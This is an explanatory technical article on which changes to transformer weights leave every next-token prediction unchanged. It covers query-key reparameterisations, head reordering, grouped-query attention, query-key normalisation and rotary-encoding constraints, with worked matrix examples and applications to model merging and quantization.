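# Equivalent weights in transformers: which changes leave every next-token prediction the same

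## What it means for two sets of weights to be the same model

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Its learned weights, which are large matrices of numbers, determine these probabilities. Two transformers can differ in nearly every matrix entry and still give the same probabilities after every possible text. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) gives one of the simplest examples, in which doubling one matrix in an attention layer and halving the matrix paired with it leaves every prediction unchanged.

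Whether two sets of weights are the same model matters to anyone who compares, merges or edits trained models, and especially to anyone who tries to read an algorithm off the weights. If a pattern in the weights disappears when someone rewrites the model in an equivalent form, it was a property of those particular weights, not of the model. How the parts of the model connect determines which rewrites preserve its predictions.

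### The parts and their notation

The embedding matrix W_E has one row of d numbers for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. A token's row is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector of width d that the model keeps at each position in the text. The stream then passes through a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each of these layers computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

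Write x_i for the row vector that enters a layer at position i. An attention layer consists of several heads, and each head has four matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V have size d by d_h, where the head width d_h is much smaller than d (often 64). W_O has size d_h by d. The head works in three steps:

1. It forms a query x_i W_Q and a key x_j W_K, and from them the attention logit s_ij = (x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)ᵀ / √d_h, for each position j up to i. A decoder-only model, the type at issue throughout, never uses later tokens.
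2. A softmax, which exponentiates each number and divides by the total, turns the logits for position i into attention weights a_ij that sum to one.
3. The head adds Σ_j a_ij x_j W_V W_O to the stream at position i.

Without rotary position encoding, a head's query and key matrices affect its output only through the query-key product W_Q W_Kᵀ, which determines the attention logits. The value and output matrices affect it only through the value-output product W_V W_O, which determines what the head writes for given attention weights. Textbooks usually concatenate the heads' results and multiply them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting this matrix into one block per head and summing the heads' outputs gives the same result, so each head can have its own W_O.

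The MLP multiplies x by a matrix W_1, applies a nonlinear activation function to each entry separately, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W_2. The entries between the two multiplications are its neurons. ReLU, a simple activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. Many recent models add a third matrix for gating.

Before each layer and again after the last one, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard length. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, and LayerNorm does the same after subtracting their mean. Both then multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, the gain. The unembedding matrix W_U, of size d by V, maps the last normalised vector to one logit per vocabulary token, and a softmax converts the logits to probabilities. The model encodes word order either by adding a vector to the embedding or, in rotary models (RoPE),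 by rotating queries and keys.

The formulas above leave out biases, the constants that some layers add. Elhage and colleagues also omit them, since a coordinate that always equals one can serve the same purpose. In code, however, rescaling a matrix without accounting for its bias can change the function, as Kim notes.

Papers orient these vectors and matrices differently, which causes mistakes. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) uses row vectors and the sizes just given. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) also uses row vectors but stores W_O transposed. Kim and Elhage and colleagues use column vectors.

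| Source | Vectors | W_Q | W_O | Query-key product | Value-output product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolanowsky and colleagues | rows | d × d_h | d_h × d | W_Q W_Kᵀ | W_V W_O |
| Tran and colleagues | rows | d × d_h | d × d_h | W_Q W_Kᵀ | W_V W_Oᵀ |
| Elhage and colleagues; Kim | columns | d_h × d | d × d_h | W_Qᵀ W_K | W_O W_V |

For the same head, the query-key product is the same matrix in every row of the table, but the value-output product is transposed in the last row.

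### Equal predictions on every input

Two weight settings are functionally equivalent if they give the same next-token probabilities for every input sequence. A rule that turns one weight setting into another is a reparameterisation, and it is function-preserving if the two settings are functionally equivalent. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) treat functional equivalence as the strictest of several notions of sameness in their survey, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. The looser ones require only equal loss, equal outputs on a particular batch of data, or equality on average over a distribution.

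The definition above excludes one of the symmetries that Wolanowsky and colleagues list, a shuffle of the vocabulary applied to the embedding and the unembedding together. This shuffle preserves the model up to a relabelling of tokens, but it moves the probability of "cat" to another token's index unless someone shuffles the tokenizer's dictionary as well. The definition does allow the two models to have different shapes. *All or None* (2024) characterises the next-token predictors that share one set of probabilities even when their final vectors have different widths. The changes discussed here keep every matrix the same size.

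Two models can give the same probabilities with different logits. Take three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 give the same probabilities, because the extra factor e⁵ appears in every numerator and in the denominator, and cancels. Adding a constant to every logit is the only change to the logits that preserves the probabilities, since the logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus a number common to all tokens. The constant may differ between inputs. Adding one fixed vector to every column of the unembedding matrix W_U changes the logits in this way. Interpretability researchers routinely make use of this. TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformer*, a documentation page for a library that exposes the internals of transformers, describes a function that subtracts the mean from the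 unembedding weights, which changes the logits but not the log probabilities.

Close agreement on a test set is much weaker than equivalence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of length ten, so a test can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Models whose predictions are nearly equal can also lack the structural similarity that exact equality would guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, construct pairs of models that show this. They shuffle the unembedding vectors among the tokens, move each input's final vector to match, and then lengthen all the unembedding vectors. Both models become nearly certain of the same token for each input, so the KL divergence between them (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) shrinks towards zero. Yet no linear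 map takes one model's final vectors to the other's, although under a mild condition such a map would have to exist if the predictions were exactly equal. In a follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) remark that independently trained models will almost never match exactly, even when trained on the same data.

Two sets of weights can be equivalent even if measurements of them differ slightly, because equivalence is defined in exact arithmetic and computers round. When Kim rescaled pairs of matrices in a model with 123.8 million parameters, the validation loss changed very slightly, even though the rescaling cancels exactly on paper. We establish equivalence by doing the algebra, and use numerical checks to catch mistakes in carrying it out.

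Equivalent sets of weights can also produce different internal activations. In Kim's example, every query vector doubles and every key vector halves. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that if a function-preserving change alters a quantity computed from internal activations, that quantity is a property of the parameterisation and not of the model. Gradients, which training uses to adjust weights, can differ too. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) contains a theorem that rescalings of this kind can put a model's components in any order by raw gradient size without changing the function.

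### How a change cancels

Nearly every function-preserving change in a transformer rests on one identity. If S is an invertible matrix, meaning that some other matrix S⁻¹ undoes it, then AB = (AS)(S⁻¹B). Here is a case small enough to check by hand:

```
A  = | 1  2 |    B    = |  1   0 |    AB          = |  5  2 |
     | 3  4 |           |  2   1 |                  | 11  4 |

S  = | 1  1 |    S⁻¹  = |  1  -1 |
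     | 0  1 |           |  0   1 |

AS = | 1  3 |    S⁻¹B = | -1  -1 |    (AS)(S⁻¹B)  = |  5  2 |
     | 3  7 |           |  2   1 |                  | 11  4 |
```

For the input row vector x = (1, 1), the original pair produces (4, 6) in the middle and (16, 6) at the end. The altered pair produces (4, 10) in the middle and the same (16, 6) at the end, so someone who compared only the middle vectors would think the networks were different.

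The trick works only when the second matrix is applied directly to the output of the first. With a ReLU between them, the altered version can give a different output. For x = (−7.5, 3.5), the original first matrix gives (3, −1), the ReLU turns this into (3, 0), and the second matrix gives (3, 0). In the altered version, the first matrix gives (3, 2), the ReLU leaves this unchanged, and the second matrix gives (1, −1). Attention heads allow far more changes than MLP neurons do because they contain pairs of matrices with no nonlinearity between them.

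For queries and keys, the second factor is W_Kᵀ, so the matching change is W_Q → W_Q S and W_K → W_K(S⁻¹)ᵀ. Omitting the last transpose generally changes the model, but it causes no error because the matrices still have the right size. A test with a diagonal S will not catch this mistake, because a diagonal matrix equals its own transpose.

### Groups, and the difference between some changes and all of them

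Function-preserving changes come in families called groups. A group includes the change that does nothing, and every change in it can be reversed by a change in the group. Making two of its changes in a row always has the same effect as making a single change in the group. For example, the six ways of turning or flipping an equilateral triangle onto itself form a group. The invertible n × n matrices also form a group, called GL(n), and the matrix S above belongs to GL(2).

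The orthogonal matrices form a smaller group inside GL(n), called O(n), that matters just as much. They are the rotations and reflections, which keep all lengths and angles, and the inverse of each one is its transpose. S is not orthogonal, because it sends (1, 0), of length 1, to (1, 1), of length √2. Permutation matrices, which only reorder coordinates, are orthogonal. Choosing a matrix in GL(64) means choosing 4,096 numbers, while O(64) leaves only 2,016 free. So when a component of the model can be changed by any matrix in O(n) but not by every matrix in GL(n), about half of the freedom to change its weights is lost.

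It takes a line or two of algebra to show that a change preserves every prediction, because S cancels with S⁻¹. To show that a list of such changes is complete, one must prove that no other pair of weight settings gives the same predictions. Wolanowsky and colleagues prove that their group of changes preserves a whole language model, but they state that it is not the largest possible group. For instance, it omits rescaling a normalisation gain and dividing the same factors out of the next matrix.

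Some differences in weights leave the outputs unchanged only because of the particular values involved, and no general rule lists all such cases. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives two examples. If a ReLU neuron is inactive on every input, its outgoing weights can be anything. If two neurons are identical, their outgoing weights can shift from one to the other as long as the sum stays the same. Zhao and colleagues cite a simpler example, a single neuron that computes ReLU(ax + b). When a = 0, it outputs zero whether b is 0 or −1, but no rescaling or reordering turns one setting into the other. Uniqueness theorems, such as the one Tran and colleagues restate for attention layers, therefore include conditions that exclude these special cases.

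### A checklist for equivalence

To see what has to stay fixed, take a model with one attention layer, no MLP and no normalisation. Let e_i be the embedding row of the token at position i. The output logits at that position are

e_i W_U + Σ_heads Σ_j a_ij e_j W_V W_O W_U,

and the attention weights a_ij come from the numbers e_i W_Q W_Kᵀ e_jᵀ. No matrix appears alone. The predictions depend on the weights only through products that run all the way from an embedding to an output logit, or from two embeddings to an attention logit. These are path products, and Elhage and colleagues built their analysis of small transformers on expanding a model into them. A deeper model has more routes, and its MLPs and normalisation steps interrupt the multiplication, which adds further requirements. Altogether, two weight settings are functionally equivalent if they agree on the following:

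1. The attention logits, up to one constant per query. The softmax over keys ignores a number added to all of a query's logits, just as the final softmax does.
2. The activations of the MLP neurons, up to changes that the next matrix undoes. Swapping two neurons is harmless if the matching rows of W_2 swap too.
3. The path products into every attention logit, neuron and output logit, counting normalisation gains as matrices on the route and starting afresh from the neurons after each MLP.
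4. The lengths that normalisation divides by. Applying an invertible matrix to the whole residual stream, and undoing it wherever a layer takes its input, preserves every path product. It can still change the model, because a matrix like S stretches some vectors and not others.
5. The way positions enter. A rotary encoding inserts a rotation between W_Q and W_Kᵀ, so S and its inverse no longer meet unless S can move past the rotation.

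If everything on the list matches up to some depth, the attention weights and neurons there match, so the sums that make up the next layer's logits and activations match too, and so on up to the probabilities. Two models with the same probabilities do not always match on everything on the list, though the exceptions are special cases. For example, a head whose value-output product is zero adds nothing to the residual stream, so its attention logits can take any values without changing the predictions.

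## Attention logits: how query and key matrices can change together

In a head without rotary position encoding, replace W_Q with W_Q A and W_K with W_K A⁻ᵀ, where A is any invertible matrix of size d_h by d_h and A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of its inverse. The new query-key product is

(W_Q A)(W_K A⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q A A⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ,

so every attention logit keeps its value, for every pair of positions and every input. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, proves the rule for column vectors, and SS (2026), in *Your Query Is My Key*, gives it in the form above.

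### An example in which every entry changes

Take a residual stream of width 3 and a head of width 2:

```
A   = | 2  1 |      A⁻ᵀ      = |  2  -3 |
      | 3  2 |                 | -1   2 |

W_Q = | 1  0 |      W_Q A    = |  2   1 |
      | 0  1 |                 |  3   2 |
      | 1  1 |                 |  5   3 |

W_K = | 0  1 |      W_K A⁻ᵀ  = | -1   2 |
      | 2  1 |                 |  3  -4 |
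      | 1  0 |                 |  2  -3 |

W_Q W_Kᵀ  =  (W_Q A)(W_K A⁻ᵀ)ᵀ  =  | 0  2  1 |
                                   | 1  1  0 |
                                   | 1  3  1 |
```

The change alters all twelve entries of W_Q and W_K. Suppose three tokens enter the layer as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so that their queries and keys are the rows of the matrices. The third token's query changes from (1, 1) to (5, 3), but its dot products with the three keys stay at 1, 3 and 1. After division by √2 and softmax, the attention weights also stay the same, at about 0.164, 0.673 and 0.164. Using W_K A⁻¹, without the transpose, would instead give dot products of −9, 5 and 7.

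The first token's query has a product of 2 with the second token's key, while the second token's query has a product of 1 with the first token's key. A doesn't change these products, so no choice of A can remove the asymmetry or, in general, make the query and key matrices equal. As SS points out, a head with W_Q = W_K has a symmetric product, and no token in it can have a negative logit for itself. Tying the matrices therefore restricts what a head can compute, so a tied head is not just an ordinary head written differently.

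### How many free parameters

A has d_h² entries, and nearly any values for them give an invertible matrix, so each head has d_h² free parameters that affect no prediction. SS adds the condition that W_Q and W_K have full column rank, which holds for generic weights, meaning all weights except a set of measure zero. In GPT-2 small, where d is 768 and d_h is 64, one head's query and key matrices have 98,304 entries and 4,096 free parameters, or about 4% as many. Because A mixes whole columns, these free parameters do not correspond to particular entries of the matrices.

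Morrow reaches the same count in a second way, by looking for small changes to W_Q and W_K that leave their product the same to first order. These changes form a space of dimension d_h². If a layer divides a stream of width d among H heads of width d/H, the redundant share of its query and key parameters is 1/(2H), which is half for a single full-width head and a twelfth for six heads. Morrow suggests that this may partly explain why several heads work better than one. The paper's experiments check the algebra but don't test that suggestion. Testing it would be hard because splitting a layer into more heads also lowers the rank of each head's query-key product.

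These changes must be made separately within each head. Code usually stores the query matrices of all heads side by side as one d by d matrix, but multiplying that whole matrix by one large invertible matrix would mix queries from different heads, and each head computes its own dot products and softmax. For the twelve heads of GPT-2 small, the allowed changes have 12 × 4,096 = 49,152 free parameters per layer, compared with 589,824 for an unrestricted d by d matrix.

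### The fixed scale

Kim's doubling and halving of paired matrices is the case in which A is twice the identity. The halving is necessary because nothing else in the head can offset the doubling, including the divisor √d_h, which the architecture fixes. If W_Q doubles in the example and W_K stays the same, the third token's largest attention weight rises from 0.67 to 0.89.

Morrow leaves the divisor √d_h out of the formulas because the weights can absorb it. Omitting it doesn't change which functions a head can compute, but it matters when moving a particular set of weights between two programs if only one of them divides by √d_h. Moving weights from that program to the other requires dividing W_Q by √d_h.

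### What the softmax ignores, and the two biases

Because the softmax ignores any number added to all of one query's logits, a head's two biases have different effects. With a query bias b_Q and a key bias b_K, the product of query i and key j expands to

(x_i W_Q + b_Q)(x_j W_K + b_K)ᵀ = x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ + b_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ + x_i W_Q b_Kᵀ + b_Q b_Kᵀ.

The last two terms don't contain j, so they are the same for all keys and cancel in the softmax. The key bias b_K appears only in these terms, so it can take any value without changing the attention weights. The query bias remains in the second term, which depends on the key but not on the query. This term raises or lowers a token's logit by the same amount for every query.

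In the worked example, a key bias of (1, 0) changes the third token's products from 1, 3, 1 to 2, 4, 2 and leaves the attention weights the same. A query bias of (1, 0) changes the original products to 1, 5, 2 and raises the largest weight from 0.67 to 0.85.

When A changes the query and key matrices, b_Q has to become b_Q A. Changing b_K to b_K A⁻ᵀ keeps the logits the same, but leaving b_K unchanged or deleting it still gives the same predictions. A model with a query bias can also be equivalent to one without. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) notes that if the vectors entering the layer contain a constant direction, W_Q can use it to supply the same term as the bias.

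Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, tested whether key biases affect a model's output. They replaced the key biases of RoBERTa and BART with zeros, ones, tens or random numbers between −5 and 5. No entry of the final hidden states changed by more than 0.0001, a difference they attributed to rounding. Random query biases changed some entries in RoBERTa-base by more than 10. On a sentiment task, a RoBERTa-large classifier stayed at 96.4% accuracy with random key biases but fell to 70.1% with random query biases. These models add position information to the embeddings. In a rotary model, the key bias does have an effect, because the encoding rotates it by an angle that depends on the key's position.

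### Reordering whole heads

An attention layer sums the outputs of its heads, so swapping heads 3 and 7 leaves its output the same if all four matrices of each head move together, along with any biases the head has. In code that stores the heads side by side, the swap moves blocks of columns in W_Q, W_K and W_V and the matching blocks of rows in W_O. If only the query and key blocks move, head 3's attention weights are applied to head 7's value-output product, which changes the model.

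There are 479,001,600 ways to order twelve heads. Reordering is a separate freedom from the choice of A, because no gradual series of function-preserving changes leads from one order to another when the heads have different query-key products. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, prove that, under mild conditions, an attention layer without rotary encoding has no freedom beyond reordering heads and changing the two matrix pairs inside each head.

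### Several query heads with one key head

Most current models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share keys and values. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (Raschka) reports that it has largely replaced the older arrangement of one key head per query head. *Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, 2026) gives 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads as typical.

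Query heads that share a key head must also share the same A. Suppose two query heads in a group change by A₁ and A₂. To keep the logits the same, the key matrix would have to become W_K A₁⁻ᵀ for the first head and W_K A₂⁻ᵀ for the second. If the shared W_K has full column rank, these are equal only when A₁ = A₂. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) contains a lemma to this effect for orthogonal matrices, with one matrix per group, and the same argument works for any invertible A. A typical layer with 8 key heads of width 128 therefore has 8 × 16,384 = 131,072 free parameters in its queries and keys, compared with 524,288 if each of its 32 query heads had its own key head.

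Reordering is also more restricted. Query heads can swap places within their group if their blocks of W_Q and W_O move together, and whole groups can swap places if their keys and values move too. A query head can't move to another group by itself, because it would then use that group's keys. For 32 query heads in 8 groups, this allows about 4 × 10¹⁵ of the 3 × 10³⁵ possible orders.

### Normalised queries and keys

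Many open models of 2025 and 2026 apply RMSNorm to the queries and keys before taking their dot product. Raschka lists OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Gemma 3, Qwen3, MiniMax, GLM-4.5 and Sarvam 30B. The normalization is meant to keep attention logits from growing during training, since that growth can make training unstable. It also removes almost all of the freedom described so far to change the query and key matrices without changing the model's predictions.

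Qwen3 and Gemma 3 normalise each head separately, according to Bertsch and colleagues. Write n(q) for a query divided by the root mean square of its entries, and G_Q and G_K for diagonal matrices holding the learned gains. Leaving rotary encoding aside, the logit is now

s_ij = n(x_i W_Q) G_Q G_K n(x_j W_K)ᵀ / √d_h.

If W_Q doubles, each query and its root mean square double, so n(x_i W_Q) stays the same. The same holds for W_K, so the overall scale of either matrix can change on its own without affecting the logits. The gains now set the size of the logits.

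However, implementations add a constant ε to the mean square to avoid dividing by zero. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the scale cancels exactly only when ε is zero. With ε at 10⁻⁶ and a query whose entries have a mean square of 1, doubling W_Q changes the normalised query by about four parts in ten million. The rescaled model is therefore not quite functionally equivalent to the original, though few tests would detect the difference.

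A general A changes the attention weights when queries and keys are normalised, because it stretches some queries more than others and the normalisation divides by their lengths. If the head in the worked example normalises its queries and keys with all gains equal to one, the third token's attention weights are 0.293, 0.413 and 0.293 with the original matrices. With W_Q A and W_K A⁻ᵀ, they are 0.334, 0.346 and 0.320.

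To find out what does survive, let W_Q become W_Q A and W_K become W_K B, and let the product of the gains go from D = G_Q G_K to D′. Assume that ε is zero, that no gain is zero, and that queries and keys can point in any direction. The logits stay the same if, for all q and k,

q A D′ Bᵀ kᵀ = f(q) g(k) q D kᵀ,

where f(q) is the factor by which A stretches q, and g(k) the factor by which B stretches k.

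1. Fix k. The two sides are zero for the same queries q, so the vector A D′ Bᵀ kᵀ must be a multiple of D kᵀ.
2. This holds for every k, which is possible only if the multiple is always the same number λ. So A D′ Bᵀ = λD.
3. Then f(q) g(k) = λ for all q and k, so A stretches every vector equally, and so does B. Each of them is a number times an orthogonal matrix. Call the orthogonal parts O and P.
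4. What remains is O D′ Pᵀ = D. Multiplying each side by its own transpose gives O D′² Oᵀ = D². If the entries of D² are all different, O can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs, and the same goes for P.

So we can reorder the query and key coordinates of a trained head of this kind if we reorder the gains with them, and we can flip the sign of a coordinate in W_Q and W_K together. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves the matching result for reorderings and sign flips that pass through RMSNorm on the residual stream. The only continuous changes are to the two overall scales and to the gains, where we can multiply a coordinate's query gain by any positive factor if we divide its key gain by the same factor. If all heads in a layer share one set of gains, they must also share the same reordering.

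The gains do most of the damage. *IMU-1* (2026), which describes a small language model, replaces them with a single learned number. D is then a multiple of the identity, step 4 no longer singles out any coordinates, and W_Q and W_K can both be multiplied by any one orthogonal matrix. This holds even when ε is above zero, since *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) shows that RMSNorm with a single gain lets every orthogonal matrix pass through. QUEST, a variant that Tao and colleagues include in their comparisons, normalises only the keys, and again one orthogonal matrix can act on both sides. For a head of width 128, ignoring ε and rotary encoding, the counts are:

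| Normalisation | Allowed changes to W_Q and W_K | Continuous free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | any invertible A, with A⁻ᵀ for the keys | 16,384 |
| Keys only, no gains (QUEST) | one orthogonal matrix for both; any scale for W_K | 8,129 |
| Both, a single gain (IMU-1) | one orthogonal matrix for both; any scale for each | 8,130 |
| Both, a gain per coordinate (Qwen3, Gemma 3) | reordering and sign flips; any scale for each | 2, plus 128 exchanges between gains |

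OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 use what Bertsch and colleagues describe as layerwise normalisation, which computes one root mean square over the queries of all heads together and another over the keys. Rescaling a single head's W_Q would change the divisor for every other head, so only the scale of the whole layer's query matrix is free. The heads can still swap positions. When the heads are split across machines, the machines have to exchange information before any of them can normalise. *SwiftQK* (2026) aims to reduce this overhead.

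With normalisation, the key bias can also affect the attention weights. Without it, the term x_i W_Q b_Kᵀ is the same for every key, so the softmax cancels it. With it, the term is divided by each key's own root mean square and can differ between keys. Qwen3 has no key bias, because its developers removed the query, key and value biases of Qwen2 when they introduced the normalisation (*The novelty exposed*, 2026).

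Tao and colleagues object to normalising queries and keys because, they argue, the lengths carry information. A longer query makes attention sharper, and a longer key makes a token count for more with every query. To test this, they shuffled the lengths of keys between sequences in models with 190 million parameters. The loss rose by 0.188 with ordinary attention and by only 0.00012 with normalised queries and keys. I put less weight on the first result than on the second, which fits the algebra because length has almost no effect in a normalised head, even when ε isn't zero.

 

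In the worked example, the first and third keys both have length 1 under the original matrices. Under the new matrices, their lengths are √5 and √13, but every attention weight stays the same. These models use rotary encoding, which restricts the choice of A but still lets the key lengths change. The same shuffle applied to an equivalent set of weights could therefore raise the loss by a different amount.

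## Positional encodings: why rotary models allow fewer changes

Without a positional encoding, two vectors get the same attention logit no matter how far apart they are in the text. Older models supply word order by adding a position vector to each token's embedding, which does not restrict the choice of A. Most current models rotate the queries and keys instead. For a head of width 128, the rotation reduces the number of free parameters in A from 16,384 to 128.

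### Position vectors added to the embeddings

In GPT-2, the vector that enters the first layer at position m is x_m = e_m + p_m, where e_m is the token's embedding row and p_m is row m of a learned table. The original 2017 transformer instead used a fixed table of sines and cosines of m at d/2 frequencies. Tran and colleagues observe that either kind of addition only shifts the input to attention. The head still takes the dot product of x_m W_Q and x_n W_K, so A and A⁻ᵀ cancel as before.

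Changing the basis of the whole residual stream with an invertible matrix S means applying S to the vectors in the position table as well as to the embeddings, because (e_m + p_m)S = e_m S + p_m S. Suppose S flips the sign of the first of two coordinates, the token's embedding e_m is (1, 0), and its position vector p_m is (0.84, 0.54). Their sum, (1.84, 0.54), should become (−1.84, 0.54). If only the embedding changes, the sum is (−0.16, 0.54) instead, and no later matrix can correct this error for all tokens and positions at once.

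With a learned table, we replace each position vector p_m by p_m S. A fixed sinusoidal table isn't stored among the weights, so S would have to satisfy p_m S = p_m at every position. Because the frequencies all differ, the vectors at any d consecutive positions span the whole stream, so only the identity matrix leaves them all unchanged, which rules out even reordering the coordinates. To use any other S, we can store the vectors p_m S as if they were learned, but this changes the program as well as the weights. The fixed table doesn't restrict A, which acts inside the head after the position vectors are added.

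A learned table also makes it possible to add a vector c to every token embedding and subtract it from every position vector without changing any of their sums. This works even in models that reuse the embedding matrix as the unembedding, because c then adds the same number to every output logit, which doesn't change the softmax output.

### What a rotation between query and key rules out

Rotary encoding groups a head's d_h coordinates into d_h/2 pairs, or planes. At position m, it turns plane u by the angle mφ_u, where φ_u = 10000^(−2(u−1)/d_h) in the standard version. For a head of width 128, the first plane turns by one radian per token, and the last needs about 54,000 tokens for a full turn. Write R_m for the matrix that makes all these turns. The query is now x_m W_Q R_m and the key x_n W_K R_n. Since R_m R_nᵀ = R_(m−n), the attention logit is

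s_mn = x_m W_Q R_(m−n) W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ / √d_h.

Let W_Q become W_Q A and W_K become W_K B, and assume both matrices have full column rank.

1. To keep every logit the same, we need A R_t Bᵀ = R_t at every distance t.
2. At distance 1, this gives Bᵀ = R_1⁻¹ A⁻¹ R_1. Putting this into the condition for distance 2 gives A R_1 = R_1 A, so A commutes with R_1 and B is again A⁻ᵀ. As R_t is R_1 applied t times, A commutes with every R_t.
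3. Cut A into 2 × 2 blocks, with A_uv in the rows of plane u and the columns of plane v. Each block must satisfy A_uv R(φ_v) = R(φ_u) A_uv, where R(φ) is the rotation of one plane by φ.
4. Treat each plane as the complex numbers, so that R(φ) multiplies by e^(iφ). Every real 2 × 2 matrix then has the form z ↦ pz + qz̄ for two complex numbers p and q, where z̄ is the conjugate of z. The condition becomes p e^(iφ_v) = p e^(iφ_u) and q e^(−iφ_v) = q e^(iφ_u). So p is zero unless φ_u and φ_v are equal, and q is zero unless they sum to zero, up to whole turns.
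5. The standard frequencies are all different and lie between 0 and 1. Every block between different planes is therefore zero, and within a plane only p survives. With p = a + ib, the block is

```
| a  -b |
| b   a |
```

This block rotates its plane by some angle and scales lengths by s = √(a² + b²). The matching block for the keys rotates by the same angle and scales lengths by 1/s. The angle and s are free in each plane, so a head of width 128, which has 64 planes, has 128 free parameters.

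*MeRoTune* (Faroz, 2026) proves the block structure with the complex numbers of step 4. *Power Law Graph Attention* (Gokden, 2026) states the exact condition on the frequencies: no two may be equal or sum to a multiple of 2π, and none may be a multiple of π. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026) arrives at the same group. It also confirms on GPT-2 models that valid changes preserve the outputs to machine precision and invalid ones cause large errors. Because GPT-2 has no rotary encoding, that experiment supports the general rule for A more than the rotary one.

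Query heads that share a key head must share these turns and scales. In a layer with 8 key heads of width 128, the allowed changes to queries and keys have 1,024 free parameters, compared with 131,072 without rotary encoding.

### Changes that fail only at a distance

This example uses one plane, with query (1, 0) and key (0, 1), and omits the divisor √d_h. Each change below keeps the query-key product W_Q W_Kᵀ the same.

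| Change to the query and key | Logit with no rotation | Logit after a quarter turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 |
| diag(2, 1) on the query, diag(1/2, 1) on the key | 0 | −2 |
| Double the query, halve the key | 0 | −1 |
| Flip the sign of the second coordinate in both | 0 | 1 |

The change in the second row doubles the query to (2, 0) and leaves the key at (0, 1). A quarter turn rotates the query to (0, −2), so the logit is −2. Doubling both query coordinates and halving both key coordinates leaves the logits unchanged, because the scale is the same in every direction of the plane.

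The last row is a reflection, which makes the plane turn the other way. *FPTQuant* (van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2025) states its theorem for every orthogonal 2 × 2 block, which would include reflections, but the theorem holds only for rotations. Swapping the two coordinates of a plane is also a reflection, and swapping two planes exchanges their frequencies, so a rotary head allows no plain reordering of its query and key coordinates.

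Comparing W_Q W_Kᵀ before and after a change is therefore a bad test for a rotary head, since that product describes only distance zero. As Yao and colleagues point out, the logits depend on the whole family W_Q R_t W_Kᵀ, with one matrix for each distance. We can write this family with a fixed number of matrices. If Q_u and K_u are the two columns of W_Q and W_K that belong to plane u, and J is the quarter turn, then

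W_Q R_t W_Kᵀ = Σ_u [cos(tφ_u) Q_u K_uᵀ + sin(tφ_u) Q_u J K_uᵀ].

A head of width 128 has 64 such planes, and a function-preserving A must keep both products the same in each of them. Because such an A preserves each plane's products separately, two heads that differ by it remain equivalent if someone later changes the frequencies, as methods for extending a model to longer texts do.

Tests on short texts can also miss mistakes. In a standard head of width 128, the two slowest planes turn by 0.000115 and 0.000133 radians per token. Swapping them changes the angles by only 0.018 radians at a distance of 1,000 tokens, but by 0.54 radians at 30,000.

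Another possible mistake is to put the blocks on the wrong coordinates. Tran and colleagues pair neighbouring coordinates, but according to Faroz, the widely used Hugging Face code pairs coordinate j with coordinate j + d_h/2. Blocks built for one pairing mix different frequencies in a model that uses the other.

The scales of different planes are independent, so key lengths and the angles between keys can still change. For example, in a head with two planes, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) are at right angles. If we double the keys' components in the first plane and halve the queries' components there, the cosine between the keys rises from 0 to 0.6, and every logit stays the same.

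### Merging and compressing rotary models

A matters in practice to people who merge or compress models. Averaging two models' weights works better if their query and key coordinates match, so one merging method, which Faroz attributes to Li and Shen, learns an invertible matrix per head to align them. Faroz objects that in a rotary model an unrestricted matrix changes the model before any averaging. This change may not show up in the loss used to train the matrix, since that loss measures only the merged model's predictions. Restricting the matrices to turns and scales leaves 7,168 numbers to learn for each copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers with two key heads each, compared with 917,504 for unrestricted matrices.

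Quantization compresses a model by storing numbers with only a few bits, which works badly when some coordinates are much larger than others. A change of basis can spread the large values out. van Breugel and colleagues fold rotations and scalings into the query and key weights to do this. Bento and Seabra (2026), in *Gauge Quant*, consider only rotations, which leaves one angle per plane, and conclude that this is too little freedom to be useful.

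A program can also apply the change after the rotation. If it multiplies the rotated keys by T and the rotated queries by T⁻ᵀ, any invertible T cancels, because no rotation comes between the two matrices. But no weight matrix can absorb T, so the program has to do the extra multiplication each time it runs. *WUSH-KV* (2026) uses this method for the keys. With 2-bit storage of keys and values, Qwen3-8B's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on a standard text was 38.08 with no change of basis and 10.51 with the paper's transforms for both, compared with 9.72 at full precision. Without rounding, all three versions would give the same predictions.

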